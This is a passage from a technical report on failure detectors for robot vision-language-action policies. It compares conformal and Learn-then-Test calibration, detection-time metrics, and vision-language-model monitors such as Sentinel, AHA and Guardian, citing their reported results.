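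*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) adapts this method to robot warning systems. The first test used recordings of real driving. A network predicted how other road users would move, and the system warned the driver if the predicted distance to another vehicle was too small. With only 50 to 70 dangerous examples from one dataset, the share of missed dangers stayed within one or two percentage points of the chosen limit, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

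A second test used a network that predicts whether a robot will grasp and move an object successfully. With a 5% limit on missed failures, the system gave false alarms for 11% of good grasps, and with a 10% limit, for 4%. Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's predictions with random numbers. The miss rate still met its limit, but the system gave false alarms for 90% to 95% of good grasps. The random monitor has the opposite problem, since it meets its limit on false alarms but misses most failures.

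The method uses only failures to set the threshold, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how common they are. If dangerous situations become twice as frequent but otherwise stay the same, the limit on the miss rate still holds. Luo and colleagues also note that misses can be correlated. This may not matter to a single driver who rarely encounters danger, but the owner of a large fleet could see several misses together.

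Small sets of failures lead to many false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system uses only the order of the scores and has T recorded failures and a miss limit of b, its false-alarm rate must be at least 1 − (T + 1)b. With nine failures and a 5% limit, the rate is at least 50%, however good the score is.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a form of conformal prediction that allows the same 25 unsafe trajectories to be used both to build the score and to set the threshold. The lowest miss rate it can guarantee is therefore 1/26, or 3.8%. A competing classifier had to reserve ten trajectories for calibration, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%. In tests with a quadcopter, adding safe trajectories reduced false alarms while keeping the guarantee.

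Setting a threshold from failures alone limits misses, but not false alarms. The ten invented episodes from the start of the report show how the two goals can conflict. To limit false alarms to 20%, the threshold had to be 0.70. To limit misses to 20%, r = ⌊5 × 0.2⌋ = 1, so the monitor has to raise an alarm at 0.40, the lowest of the four failures' scores. No threshold meets both requirements. Even when a calibration set allows a threshold that meets both, the builder can't assume that both guarantees hold for such sets alone, because each guarantee is an average over all calibration sets, including those where the requirements conflict.

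### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that controls several error rates at once. Podolinsky and colleagues use it to set the threshold for their probe, VLA-TuG. They set one target for the false-alarm rate and one for the early detection rate, which is the share of failures with an alarm at or before onset. A failure with only a late alarm counts as a miss.

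The method tests each candidate threshold against the hypothesis that it violates at least one target. Suppose x of n successful calibration episodes trigger an alarm. The p-value for a false-alarm target a is

P(Binomial(n, a) ≤ x),

the probability of seeing so few false alarms if the true rate were exactly a. A second p-value does the same for early misses among the failures. The threshold has to pass both tests, so the method uses the larger p-value.

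For example, there might be 80 successes and 100 failures, with a false-alarm target of 20% and an early-detection target of 35%. A threshold that gives six false alarms and 50 early detections has a p-value of 0.0018 for false alarms and 0.0015 for early detection. The method uses the larger value, 0.0018. One more false alarm would raise it to 0.0053.

Testing many thresholds increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. VLA-TuG has 181 candidates and allows a 10% chance of certifying any bad threshold. Dividing the 10% equally would require a p-value below 0.06% for each candidate. *Fixed-sequence testing* is less strict. The builder decides the order of the tests in advance and stops at the first threshold that does not pass. A bad threshold can then be certified only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most the level of a single test.

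VLA-TuG orders its thresholds from low to high. The lowest ones cause too many false alarms, so a sequence of tests that began there would stop immediately. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore start from 40 points and divide the 10% equally among them, so each test requires a p-value of at most 0.25%. The threshold in the example would pass with its p-value of 0.18%, but would fail with a seventh false alarm.

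With at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration set, every threshold that passes meets both targets. This guarantee applies to the particular monitor the builder will use, whereas ordinary conformal prediction limits only the average over calibration sets. VLA-TuG uses the passing threshold with the most early detections in the calibration set. If none passes, it returns no threshold.

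With this stronger guarantee, the detector catches fewer failures. In the example, certifying a false-alarm rate of 20% requires an observed rate of at most 7.5%. With 800 successes, the observed rate could be as high as about 16%.

Luo and colleagues argue that guarantees of this kind need far more data than conformal prediction. Their formula requires 461 failures to certify a 5% miss rate with 90% confidence. The exact binomial calculation used earlier for successes requires only 45 failures if the threshold is set at their lowest score, though a threshold that low may cause many false alarms.

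### Training VLA-TuG on the steps before a failure

VLA-TuG is a recurrent network that reads a VLA's internal features. It has 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the policy's size, and takes 0.12 milliseconds per planning step on a graphics processor. Podolinsky and colleagues trained it on successes and failures of π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7.

*SAFE*'s failure labels also cover the steps after the decisive mistake, such as those showing a dropped cup on the floor. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that these steps teach a probe to recognise a failure that has already happened. They therefore label every step up to failure onset as a failure and leave the later steps out of training. Labelling the later steps as successes would be worse, since they show a failed task.

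This requires an onset time for each failure. A vision-language model, Gemini, marked the onset from the videos. If there was no single mistake, it used the moment when a person would have taken over. It also assigned each failure one of ten types, such as a failed grasp or the wrong object. Labelling cost about one cent per failed episode.

The simulated data contain 3,180 episodes, including the 1,000 from LIBERO. In the other 2,180, GR00T attempted 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a harder benchmark, and failed in 1,258 episodes. Podolinsky and colleagues also ran GR00T on eight real-robot tasks, where it failed in 254 of 399 episodes.

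The next table gives the early detection rate averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A monitor that flagged random episodes at the first step would score 20%. The unseen tasks in LIBERO-X are new individual tasks, new combinations of familiar elements such as skills and objects, or tasks that need a new skill.

| Test | VLA-TuG, seen tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen | SAFE LSTM, unseen | SAFE MLP, unseen | Mahalanobis, unseen |
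|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75% | 48% | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 71% | 47% | 51% | 39% | 29% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 68% | 40% | 40% | 42% | 31% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67% | 47% | 41% | 46% | 22% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 68% | 39% | 30% | 24% | 16% |
| Real robot | 48% | 26% | 25% | 20% | 20% |

VLA-TuG has the highest figure on unseen tasks in four of the six tests, but its clearest lead is on new skills. On the real robot, every method in the table is close to chance. VLA-TuG leads there by less than one percentage point, and *SAFE*'s LSTM overtakes it if the labelled onsets are moved one second later. Scores based only on actions also did poorly on unseen LIBERO-X tasks, averaging 14% to 29%. In 37% of the LIBERO-X failures, the robot went for the wrong object, which it can do with steady actions.

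The choice of labels greatly affected the results on LIBERO-X. On new skills, the same probe scored 39% with labels up to onset, 22% with every step of a failed episode labelled as a failure, and 26% with only the last 2.4 seconds before onset labelled. The better score with the longer period before onset is surprising, because many of those early steps should look normal. Some tasks may fail more often than others, and the probe could then learn to recognise difficult scenes from the first image. An immediate alarm would then count as an early detection, even though nothing had gone wrong yet.

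Labelled failures also let the probe predict the type of failure. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, the correct type was among its top three guesses 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 39% to 43% for always guessing the three most common types. Each type counts equally in these figures.

### How often the calibrated limits held

Podolinsky and colleagues tested the calibration in 14 runs on LIBERO-X, which differed in their unseen tasks or random seeds. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. For each false-alarm target, they report the highest early-detection target the method could certify in at least half of the runs. They compared Learn-then-Test with a constant conformal threshold and a functional conformal band. The last three columns count the runs in which the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks met its target.

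| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | Learn-then-Test | Constant conformal | Functional band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
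| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

On new episodes of seen tasks, every certified run met both its false-alarm target and its early-detection target. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee no longer applies, 40% to 86% of certified runs met the false-alarm target and 57% to 90% met the early-detection target. At the same false-alarm targets of 15% and above, the constant conformal threshold met its target in at most 21% of runs and the functional band in at most 29%.

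These percentages exclude the four to seven runs at each of those targets in which Learn-then-Test abstained. Across all 14 runs, it produced a threshold that met the false-alarm target on unseen tasks in four to six, or 29% to 43%. The runs in which it abstained may also have been the harder ones. Abstaining is still useful because the builder learns before deployment that the probe and the calibration data can't support the targets.

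Much of Learn-then-Test's remaining advantage comes from stricter thresholds. On unseen tasks, Learn-then-Test with a 20% false-alarm target had an average false-alarm rate of 15.5% and an early detection rate of 37%, compared with 15.6% and 35% for a constant conformal threshold with a 10% target. A builder could therefore get a similar monitor from ordinary conformal prediction by choosing a lower target. Learn-then-Test adds a guarantee on early detection and the option to abstain.

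Podolinsky and colleagues also criticise conformal thresholds for meeting their false-alarm targets in only 57% to 71% of runs on seen tasks. But individual runs can exceed the target without violating a guarantee on the average. At the 20% target, the constant threshold's false-alarm rate on seen tasks averaged 19.2%.

With a 20% limit on false alarms, the certified early-detection targets allow up to 65% of failures to pass without an early alarm. The real-robot tests had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration in each run, too few to certify useful targets. Even with no false alarms among 14 successes, the lowest false-alarm limit that could be certified is about 35%.

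### What the guarantee implies about an alarm

With limits on both error rates, a builder can also calculate a minimum for the share of alarms that are correct. Podolinsky and colleagues do this by putting their early-detection and false-alarm targets into the formula for that share. The result is a valid minimum because early detections are only some of all detections. It ranges from 58% to 71% across their targets, and it held in every certified run on seen tasks and in 70% to 100% of certified runs on unseen tasks.

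These minimums are high mainly because about 58% of the LIBERO-X episodes failed. With targets of 15% for both false alarms and early detection, the minimum is 58%, no better than random alarms. With targets of 20% for false alarms and 35% for early detection, it is 71%. If a policy failed in only 5% of episodes, the same targets would give a minimum of 8%. In practice, alarms were correct more often than the minimums, averaging 68% to 86% on unseen tasks.

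### Failures unlike the recorded ones

The limit on missed failures applies only to failures like those in the calibration set. Suppose a monitor gives an early alarm for 80% of wrong-object failures and 20% of failed grasps. If the calibration set contains equal numbers of each, the early detection rate is 50%. At a site where nine in ten failures are failed grasps, the rate drops to 26%, even though the rate for each type is unchanged.

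The mix of failures varied a lot between settings in Podolinsky and colleagues' data. On LIBERO-X, 37% of GR00T's failures involved the wrong object and 9% were failed grasps. On the real robot, 1% involved the wrong object and 57% were failed grasps. A detection guarantee calibrated in one setting would therefore not carry over to the other, even if the features inside the policy looked the same.

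Improving the policy can also make the recorded failures out of date. If developers use those failures to retrain the policy, the ones that remain will probably be of other kinds. The builder then has to collect new failures, which takes longer because the improved policy fails less often.

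## How early an alarm comes and what earliness costs

A detection rate counts an alarm in the last second of an episode the same as one that leaves time to step in. An alarm can come before the onset of a failure, while it is happening, or after it. Only the first kind, a prediction, gives the robot a chance to avoid the failure. In the ten invented episodes from the start of the report, the monitor detected three of the four failures but predicted only two. Its alarms in episodes 9 and 10 came 10 and 20 steps before onset, while its alarm in episode 8 came 20 steps after.

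### What the usual measures reward

Papers calculate detection time differently. Suppose the invented episodes had a limit of 200 steps. Römer and colleagues divide each alarm time by the maximum episode length and average over the detected failures, which gives 0.35. *SAFE* also includes missed failures in the average, counting each as 1, which gives 0.51 for the same alarms.

Neither version takes the onset into account. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every episode gets a perfect detection time of 0, even though it has no practical use. In Römer and colleagues' chair-pushing test, PCA with k-means flagged every episode at the start, including all the successful ones.

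Accuracy has the opposite weakness. LIBERO ends an episode when the robot completes the task, so only failures run to the time limit. A monitor that raised its alarm at the limit would classify every episode correctly, but too late to help. Results from Huang and colleagues show how much easier it becomes to detect failure towards the end of an episode. The table gives ActProbe's AUROC on unseen tasks, using the highest score up to each point.

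| Policy and benchmark | First quarter | First half | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa (simulated kitchens) | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

ActProbe receives the elapsed time as an input, so some of the near-perfect separation at the end may come from the clock.

Römer and colleagues propose *timestep-wise accuracy* (TWA) to measure correctness and speed together. It works like balanced accuracy, except that a failure detected at time t in an episode with limit T earns 1 − t/T instead of 1:

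TWA = ½ × (average credit over all failures + share of successes without an alarm).

A missed failure scores 0. The four invented failures score 0, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85, an average of 0.49. Five of the six successes have no alarm, so TWA is the mean of 0.49 and 0.83, or 0.66, compared with a balanced accuracy of 0.79. A monitor that always raises an alarm at the first step and one that never raises an alarm both have a TWA of 0.5. A monitor that flags every failure exactly at the time limit also has a TWA of 0.5, although its balanced accuracy is perfect.

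TWA still measures earliness from the start of the episode, not from the onset of the failure. If the decisive mistake comes at step 180 of 200, an alarm at that step scores only 0.10, while an alarm at the first step, when nothing has gone wrong, scores almost 1.

A higher TWA also doesn't necessarily mean earlier alarms. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with π0, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports a TWA of 0.71 for its probe and 0.65 for *SAFE*'s MLP. Together with the balanced accuracies and the detection rates estimated earlier, these figures imply that both probes raised alarms about 44% of the way through the episode on average. The *Hide-and-Seek* probe scored higher because it detected more failures and raised fewer false alarms.

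### Running totals, windows and single steps

A running total can separate failures from successes by length alone, as the earlier timer example showed. Suppose the score equals 1 at every plan, successful episodes last 30 to 50 plans, and failures run to a limit of 80. The highest total among the successes is 50, so a threshold of 50 interrupts none of them and flags every failure at plan 51, whether the mistake happened at plan 5 or plan 75. Balanced accuracy is still 100%, and TWA is 0.68. A sum over the last ten plans would be 10 in every full window, which would show that the score contains no information.

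A window also responds faster when the score contains information. Suppose the score is normally 1 but rises to 3 when the robot starts to fail, after 20 normal plans. Successful runs last up to 50 plans and may contain one harmless spike of 4. In the next table, each threshold is the highest value a successful run can reach.

| What the monitor adds up | Threshold | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, latest score only | 4 | never |
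| Last ten plans | 13 | second failing plan |
| Whole episode | 53 | twelfth failing plan |

A single-step monitor needs a threshold high enough to ignore brief spikes in successful episodes, so it misses a weaker but lasting signal. A monitor that uses a running total needs a threshold high enough for the longest successful episode, which puts the threshold far above the total early in an episode.

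Römer and colleagues found a similar pattern. With a constant threshold, running totals sometimes improved accuracy but raised alarms much later than sliding windows. In a separate comparison with per-step thresholds, single-step scores raised alarms only slightly earlier than windows and flagged most of the successful episodes. Longer windows generally improved accuracy but delayed alarms.

No single window length suited every score. The length with the highest TWA was 1 plan for RND on observations, 15 for STAC and 45 for action-chunk entropy. A long window can also amount to a running total, as FIPER's 50-plan window does on short tasks. But FIPER's per-step threshold reduces the advantage that a running total gives long episodes, because it compares totals at the same step.

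### How the false-alarm limit affects timing

A looser limit on false alarms lowers the threshold, so the same score passes it sooner or at the same step. For the six invented successes, a threshold of 0.70 gave a false-alarm rate of 14%, and 0.50 gave 29%. Suppose a failing robot's score is 0.20 at onset and rises by 0.05 with each plan. The score passes 0.50 at the seventh plan after onset and 0.70 at the eleventh, so the alarm comes four plans earlier if the false-alarm rate is doubled.

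A lower threshold can still make the average alarm time over detected failures later, because the monitor also catches failures it used to miss, sometimes near the end. If the alarms for the three detected failures came 10 steps earlier and the missed failure now triggered an alarm at step 180, the average would rise from step 70 to step 90. *SAFE*'s detection time avoids this problem because it already counts a missed failure as 1.

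Römer and colleagues conclude that conformal thresholds are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them. But the per-step threshold that gave FIPER its earlier alarms also interrupted far more successful runs, so at least some of the alarms came earlier because the threshold was easier to cross.

*SAFE* varied the tolerated false-alarm rate and plotted balanced accuracy against detection time on unseen tasks. Its probes had the best trade-off for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and for the π0 reproduction on SimplerEnv. For π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, they roughly matched the best competing method.

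People also watched the videos of failed episodes and marked when they would have taken over. If the robot froze, they marked a point a few seconds later. If it kept missing a grasp, they waited for a few attempts. If a plausible attempt ran out of time, they marked the end of the episode. An alarm before the human mark can therefore come after the first visible mistake.

At a tolerated false-alarm rate of 15%, *SAFE*'s MLP often raised alarms on LIBERO-10 before the points where people had marked the failures, for both π0 and π0-FAST. For π0-FAST, it flagged 40% of the failures after just the first step. As with VLA-TuG, the MLP may have recognised a difficult task or starting position rather than a developing failure.

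A monitor can score well by recognising difficult tasks, without observing the robot's behaviour. Suppose a policy attempts two tasks 100 times each and fails 90 times on one and 10 times on the other. A monitor that immediately flags every episode of the harder task detects 90% of all failures and interrupts 10% of all successes. Its balanced accuracy and TWA are both about 0.90, but it cannot distinguish successes from failures within either task. Such a warning might help someone decide whether to start the task, but so would a list of success rates. Computing the measures separately for each task would reveal the problem.

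### FailureSpot's step-by-step labels

Training on episode outcomes alone can make a probe raise alarms too early, so *FailureSpot* uses labels for individual steps. Annotators reviewed the episodes frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from the task, for example by missing the object, freezing or moving aimlessly. If the robot recovered and succeeded, they marked the recovery too, so a successful episode can contain failing steps.

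Labelling every training episode this way would be slow, so the method starts with the rough labels described earlier, which combine chunk disagreement with action size. An MLP or LSTM learns to predict these labels from the policy's internal features.

The next stage finds the episodes where the detector is least certain by averaging the entropy of its failure predictions over the steps of each episode. Entropy is highest when the predicted probability of failure is 50%. People label the steps of the most uncertain episodes, and the detector trains on those labels. The labelling budget was 15% of the episodes from the seen tasks, or about 22 of 150 for each policy.

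The tests used LIBERO-10, with three seen and seven unseen tasks. The table shows AUROCs for separating failing steps from normal ones on the unseen tasks. "Step labels only" is an MLP trained on the same number of labelled episodes, but without the rough labels or the selection of uncertain episodes.

| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailureSpot, MLP | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
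| FailureSpot, LSTM | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| SAFE, MLP | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| STAC-Single | 0.64 | 0.84 | – |
| Step labels only, MLP | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.38 |

*FailureSpot* leads by a wide margin on π0. On π0-FAST, it is only 0.02 ahead of STAC-Single, which needs no training, and on OpenVLA, *SAFE*'s LSTM is slightly better. FailureSpot's AUROCs for separating whole OpenVLA episodes by outcome were only 0.50 and 0.56.

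The rough labels were misleading for π0. An MLP trained on them alone had an AUROC of 0.31, so it usually scored failing steps lower than normal ones. This fits π0's most common failure, repeated grasp attempts with consistent action chunks. Yet starting from these labels gave a final AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.80 when starting from episode outcomes. This may be because a few correct labels are enough to reverse a signal that is consistently backwards. Labelling random episodes instead of uncertain ones gave an AUROC of only 0.78.

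A high AUROC for individual steps does not guarantee an early alarm, because most failing steps can come long after the failure begins. Suppose a failure begins at step 100 of a 500-step episode and lasts until the end, but the score stays low until step 150 and is high afterward. The score separates 350 of the 400 failing steps from the normal ones, giving an AUROC of 0.94, but the alarm comes 50 steps late.

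*FailureSpot* therefore also compares alarm times with the marked onsets, at 15 tolerated false-alarm rates between 2% and 90%. At the rate that gave the highest balanced accuracy for individual steps, the average alarm came before the average onset. But a builder could not know that rate in advance, because finding it requires step labels from the unseen tasks. An early average can also include many late alarms. If half the alarms came 40 steps early and half came 20 steps late, the average would still be 10 steps early.

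### From the first sign to a stopped robot

Most monitors compute a new score only when the policy makes a new plan. After the first visible sign of trouble, the monitor has to wait for that plan, compute the score, and perhaps collect evidence from further plans. If the policy plans every P seconds, the score takes c seconds to compute, and the alarm needs m plans after the first sign, the average delay is about

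P/2 + c + (m − 1)P.

The first term is P/2 because the sign appears, on average, halfway between two plans.

For example, the policy in Agia and colleagues' Close Box task plans every 0.8 seconds. At that rate, the ten-plan window in the earlier invented example, which needed two failing plans, would take 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 seconds. The running total, which needed twelve, would take 9.2 seconds. A small probe adds about a millisecond, which hardly matters in either case, but sampling a large batch of plans or querying a vision-language model can add a second or more.

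An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel 60 cm during the 1.2 seconds before the alarm. If it then slowed at 5 metres per second squared, it would stop in 0.1 seconds, after another 2.5 cm. Moving more slowly near people or fragile objects would therefore help more than making the probe faster.

Planning more often shortens the wait, but it can also make failures harder to detect, as it did for STAC on PushT. Averaging features over several steps can add a further delay. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* found that blocks of four steps worked best for OpenVLA. Because OpenVLA acts one step at a time, the detector may not respond to a sign of trouble at the start of a block until three steps later. For π0, the best block length was eight steps, the same as its planning interval, so averaging need not add a delay.

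A monitor that checks a new plan, or the features the policy used to produce it, can raise an alarm before the robot executes the plan. This helps if the plan is bad, but not if a good plan fails partway through because the object moves.

### Failures that give no warning

A firmly held cup and one that is about to slip can look the same to a camera. If the episodes are identical until the slip, no monitor can predict it better than chance. The limit on detection from the previous section also applies to the part of the episode before onset:

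share of failures flagged before onset ≤ share of successes flagged by the same point + d,

where d measures how much the two kinds of episode differ up to that point. For a sudden slip, d may be close to zero. In one of *SAFE*'s real-robot examples, the alarm came only after the object had slipped out of the gripper. In another, it came after the policy had frozen. Running out of time can be equally hard to predict, because the robot may be making normal progress until the end.

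Other failures start with a mistake that the robot often corrects. Suppose a policy sometimes misses an object and picks it up on the second attempt. If enough calibration successes include a miss, the conformal threshold will be above the score after one miss. The monitor will then raise an alarm only after the second or third miss, even if its score rose immediately after the first. A threshold low enough to trigger an alarm after one miss would interrupt attempts that the robot was about to complete.

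The right balance between early warnings and false alarms depends on the consequences of a mistake. Römer and colleagues suggest that earlier warnings may justify more false alarms in surgical assistance and on shared assembly lines. In a warehouse, a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check every alarm, so it may be better to wait for more evidence.

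## Adding a vision-language model that judges the robot's progress

Fast scores can miss a robot that smoothly puts the blanket down beside the box, or stops halfway and stays there. To detect such failures, a monitor needs information about the task and the robot's progress. A vision-language model can compare a video of the attempt with a written description of the task, without needing recorded failures. But it is slow, and its false-alarm rate has no limit unless the builder calibrates the model.

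### Sentinel's second monitor

Agia and colleagues run such a model alongside STAC, their action score. They query it twice per episode, in four steps:

1. The monitor collects the camera images from the start of the episode up to the present, about one per second.
2. It adds a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. For the chair task, the description specifies that the chair should move in a fairly straight line, without turning, until its seat is under the table.
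3. The model writes its own questions about how the robot and the objects have moved, then answers them from the images.
4. It weighs the progress so far against the time left and ends with "ok" or "failure".

The model described the videos more accurately when it generated its own questions than when Agia and colleagues supplied them. The model needs the elapsed time because a slow robot and a stalled one can look alike. The prompt also instructs the model to report a failure only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time.

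| Test | Failures detected: STAC | Model | Either | False alarms: STAC | Model | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover Object, steady failures | 12% | 85% | 88% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Close Box, mostly steady failures | 65% | 88% | 96% | 3% | 11% | 14% |
| Close Box, mostly erratic failures | 99% | 77% | 100% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Pushing a real chair | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Across the first two tests combined, adding the model raised detection from 44% to 93% and false alarms by 7 percentage points. The two monitors' misses were largely unrelated. In the second row, STAC missed 35% of failures, the model missed 12%, and both missed about 4%, as expected if the misses were independent. Their false alarms also overlapped little, so the combined false-alarm rate is nearly the sum of the two separate rates.

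When most failures were erratic, adding the vision-language model lowered overall accuracy from 96% to 91%. It caught the 1% of failures that were otherwise missed, but more than doubled the false alarms. A builder who doesn't know which failures to expect may still want to include it.

The chair test had only ten successes and ten failures. The model detected every failure and raised no false alarms, but these results are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 69% and a true false-alarm rate as high as 31%.

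### Models, prompts and late answers

These results depend on using the right model for each task. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o for the boxes and the chair, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the blanket. GPT-4o would have interrupted 95% of the successful episodes on the blanket task (Cover Object), and Claude 69% of those on the box task (Close Box). A builder can find such mismatches without needing any failed episodes, by testing each model on a separate set of successful ones.

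The results also depended on the prompt. On Cover Object, Agia and colleagues took a majority vote over three prompts: the standard one, one with a video of a successful attempt, and one with pictures of the finished task. Used alone, the prompts detected 76% to 94% of failures, with false-alarm rates of 7% to 23%. The vote detected 85%, with a false-alarm rate of 7%.

With only the latest image instead of the video, GPT-4o flagged every Close Box episode as a failure when time ran out, because it couldn't locate the lids without earlier images of them open. But on Cover Object, where the last image shows whether the blanket is on the box, Claude correctly passed 82% of successes from one image, compared with 84% from video.

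The model's alarms also came late. On Cover Object they came 12.0 seconds into the episode on average, close to the limit of about 13 seconds. The reported average for the pair is 8.7 seconds, which is earlier than the separate results can explain. Agia and colleagues tested on recorded episodes, so these times appear to leave out the wait for an answer, which averaged 14.0 seconds for GPT-4o. In a 24-second Close Box episode, the robot would have to send the query within the first 10 seconds to get an answer before the end. Agia and colleagues argue that steady failures are less urgent than erratic ones, which is reasonable for a stalled arm but less so for one carrying the wrong object to a person.

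These models all date from 2024, and Agia and colleagues expected later ones to do better. GPT-6 Astra's success at controlling a simulated gripper supports that expectation, but only indirectly, because controlling a robot and judging its progress from video are different skills.

### Models trained to explain failures

Another approach is to train a smaller model on robot failures. For *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) created about 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks by altering successful simulated demonstrations in seven ways, such as leaving the gripper open, letting the object slip or swapping in the wrong object. AHA classifies each part of a task as a success or failure and gives a reason for each failure, such as a gripper turned to the wrong angle. Duan and colleagues note that its explanations stay close to the kinds of failure in its training data.

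AHA was right on 70% of examples from new simulated tasks, 100% in a second simulator and 64% on RoboFail, a set of real-robot recordings. But several untrained models scored close to 0% on the same yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50% on a balanced set. Most likely, nearly all the examples were failures. If so, a model that always answered "no" would score close to 100%, and these results would not measure how often AHA raises false alarms.

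In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) used balanced training data and added real recordings to the simulated ones. They couldn't change what the robot had done in a recording, so they changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first one to show no progress. Guardian compares images from before and after each subtask, and it can also check a written plan before the robot starts.

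The table gives accuracy at judging finished subtasks on three sets of real recordings. RoboVQA includes people as well as robots.

| Model | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 77% | 79% |
| GPT-4o with Sentinel's prompt | 80% | 76% | 66% |
| AHA | 64% | – | – |

Sentinel's prompt didn't improve GPT-4o's judgments here and sometimes made them worse. This test may understate how well the prompt works, because Agia and colleagues wrote it for videos of attempts still in progress.

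GPT-4o's 80% on RoboFail is also far above the 55% that Duan and colleagues measured for the same model on the same recordings. The two groups may have used different examples, and they presented the images differently. Duan and colleagues packed all the views into one grid. When Pacaud and colleagues trained their own model on grids instead of separate images, its accuracy on subtasks fell from 83% to 74%. GPT-4o's measured accuracy at judging robots therefore depends heavily on the set-up.

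Training on simulation alone lowered the model's accuracy on RoboVQA from 75% to 66%, but training on both simulation and real recordings raised it to 85%.

Guardian is also much faster than the 2024 monitor. On one H100 graphics processor, it takes 4.3 seconds when it writes out its reasoning and 0.68 seconds when it answers directly. As a compromise, Pacaud and colleagues trained the model on written reasoning but had it answer directly. On subtasks, this version was right 81% of the time, compared with 83% when it wrote out its reasoning and 80% for a model never trained on written reasoning.

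Guardian is this fast partly because it looks at a few images instead of a long video. It also needs a signal that a subtask has ended. Pacaud and colleagues used a robot system that divides each task into subtasks, but many VLAs carry out the whole instruction without dividing it. If a robot stalls in the middle of a subtask, Guardian has no final image to judge.

With 77% accuracy, Guardian can still interrupt the robot often. If its error rate is the same on successes and failures, it wrongly rejects 23% of successful subtasks. If those errors are also independent, a task with four successful subtasks would finish without a false alarm only 35% of the time (0.77⁴).

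Pacaud and colleagues found that a monitor with poor judgement can lower the success rate of a real robot that retries after each reported failure. In 60 undisturbed trials, the robot succeeded 34 times without a monitor, 28 times with the untrained version of Guardian's base model, and 44 times with Guardian. When people moved or swapped objects during the trial, even the untrained model helped, raising successes from 9 to 25, while Guardian raised them to 38.

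### Three ways to combine a fast and a slow monitor

| Design | The robot stops when | Limit on false alarms | Failures it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel monitors | either reports a failure | the fast score's limit plus the model's own rate | any that either monitor detects |
| Fast score calls the model | the fast score rises and the model agrees | the fast score's limit | only those that raise the fast score |
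| Joint calibration | either reports a failure | one chosen rate for the pair | any that either detects at the calibrated settings |

Sentinel uses the first design. Agia and colleagues chose it partly because the two monitors can run at different speeds, so a late answer from the model never delays STAC. But as with any OR rule, the two false-alarm rates can add up, and STAC's conformal threshold does not limit the model's rate. Querying the model more often would shorten the wait for a verdict, but each query could raise another false alarm.

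*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) develops the second design for drones. An object detector lists what the camera image contains, and a small language model turns the list into a vector. The fast score is high when no vector from normal flights is similar to this one. Both steps together take about 0.05 seconds on the drone's computer. If the score passes its threshold, a large language model decides whether the drone should carry on or switch to a fallback, such as landing somewhere else.

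The drone keeps moving while it waits for the model's answer, so Sinha and colleagues also changed how it plans. The planner computes a path to each fallback and makes all the paths share their first K steps, where K is the longest the model may take to answer. The drone follows these steps while it waits. This usually slows it down, but it can still reach every fallback when the answer arrives.

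In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback the model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the wait for the model's answer succeeded in 23%, and one that began planning only after the danger was known succeeded in 15%. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen fallback if the answer comes in time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer. On the real drone, with written reasoning, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9, so the choice of model determines how far ahead the drone has to plan.

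The proof doesn't cover whether the model chooses well. In a text-based air taxi test, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones when it wrote out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, it called for one in 65% of dangerous situations and 6% of harmless ones.

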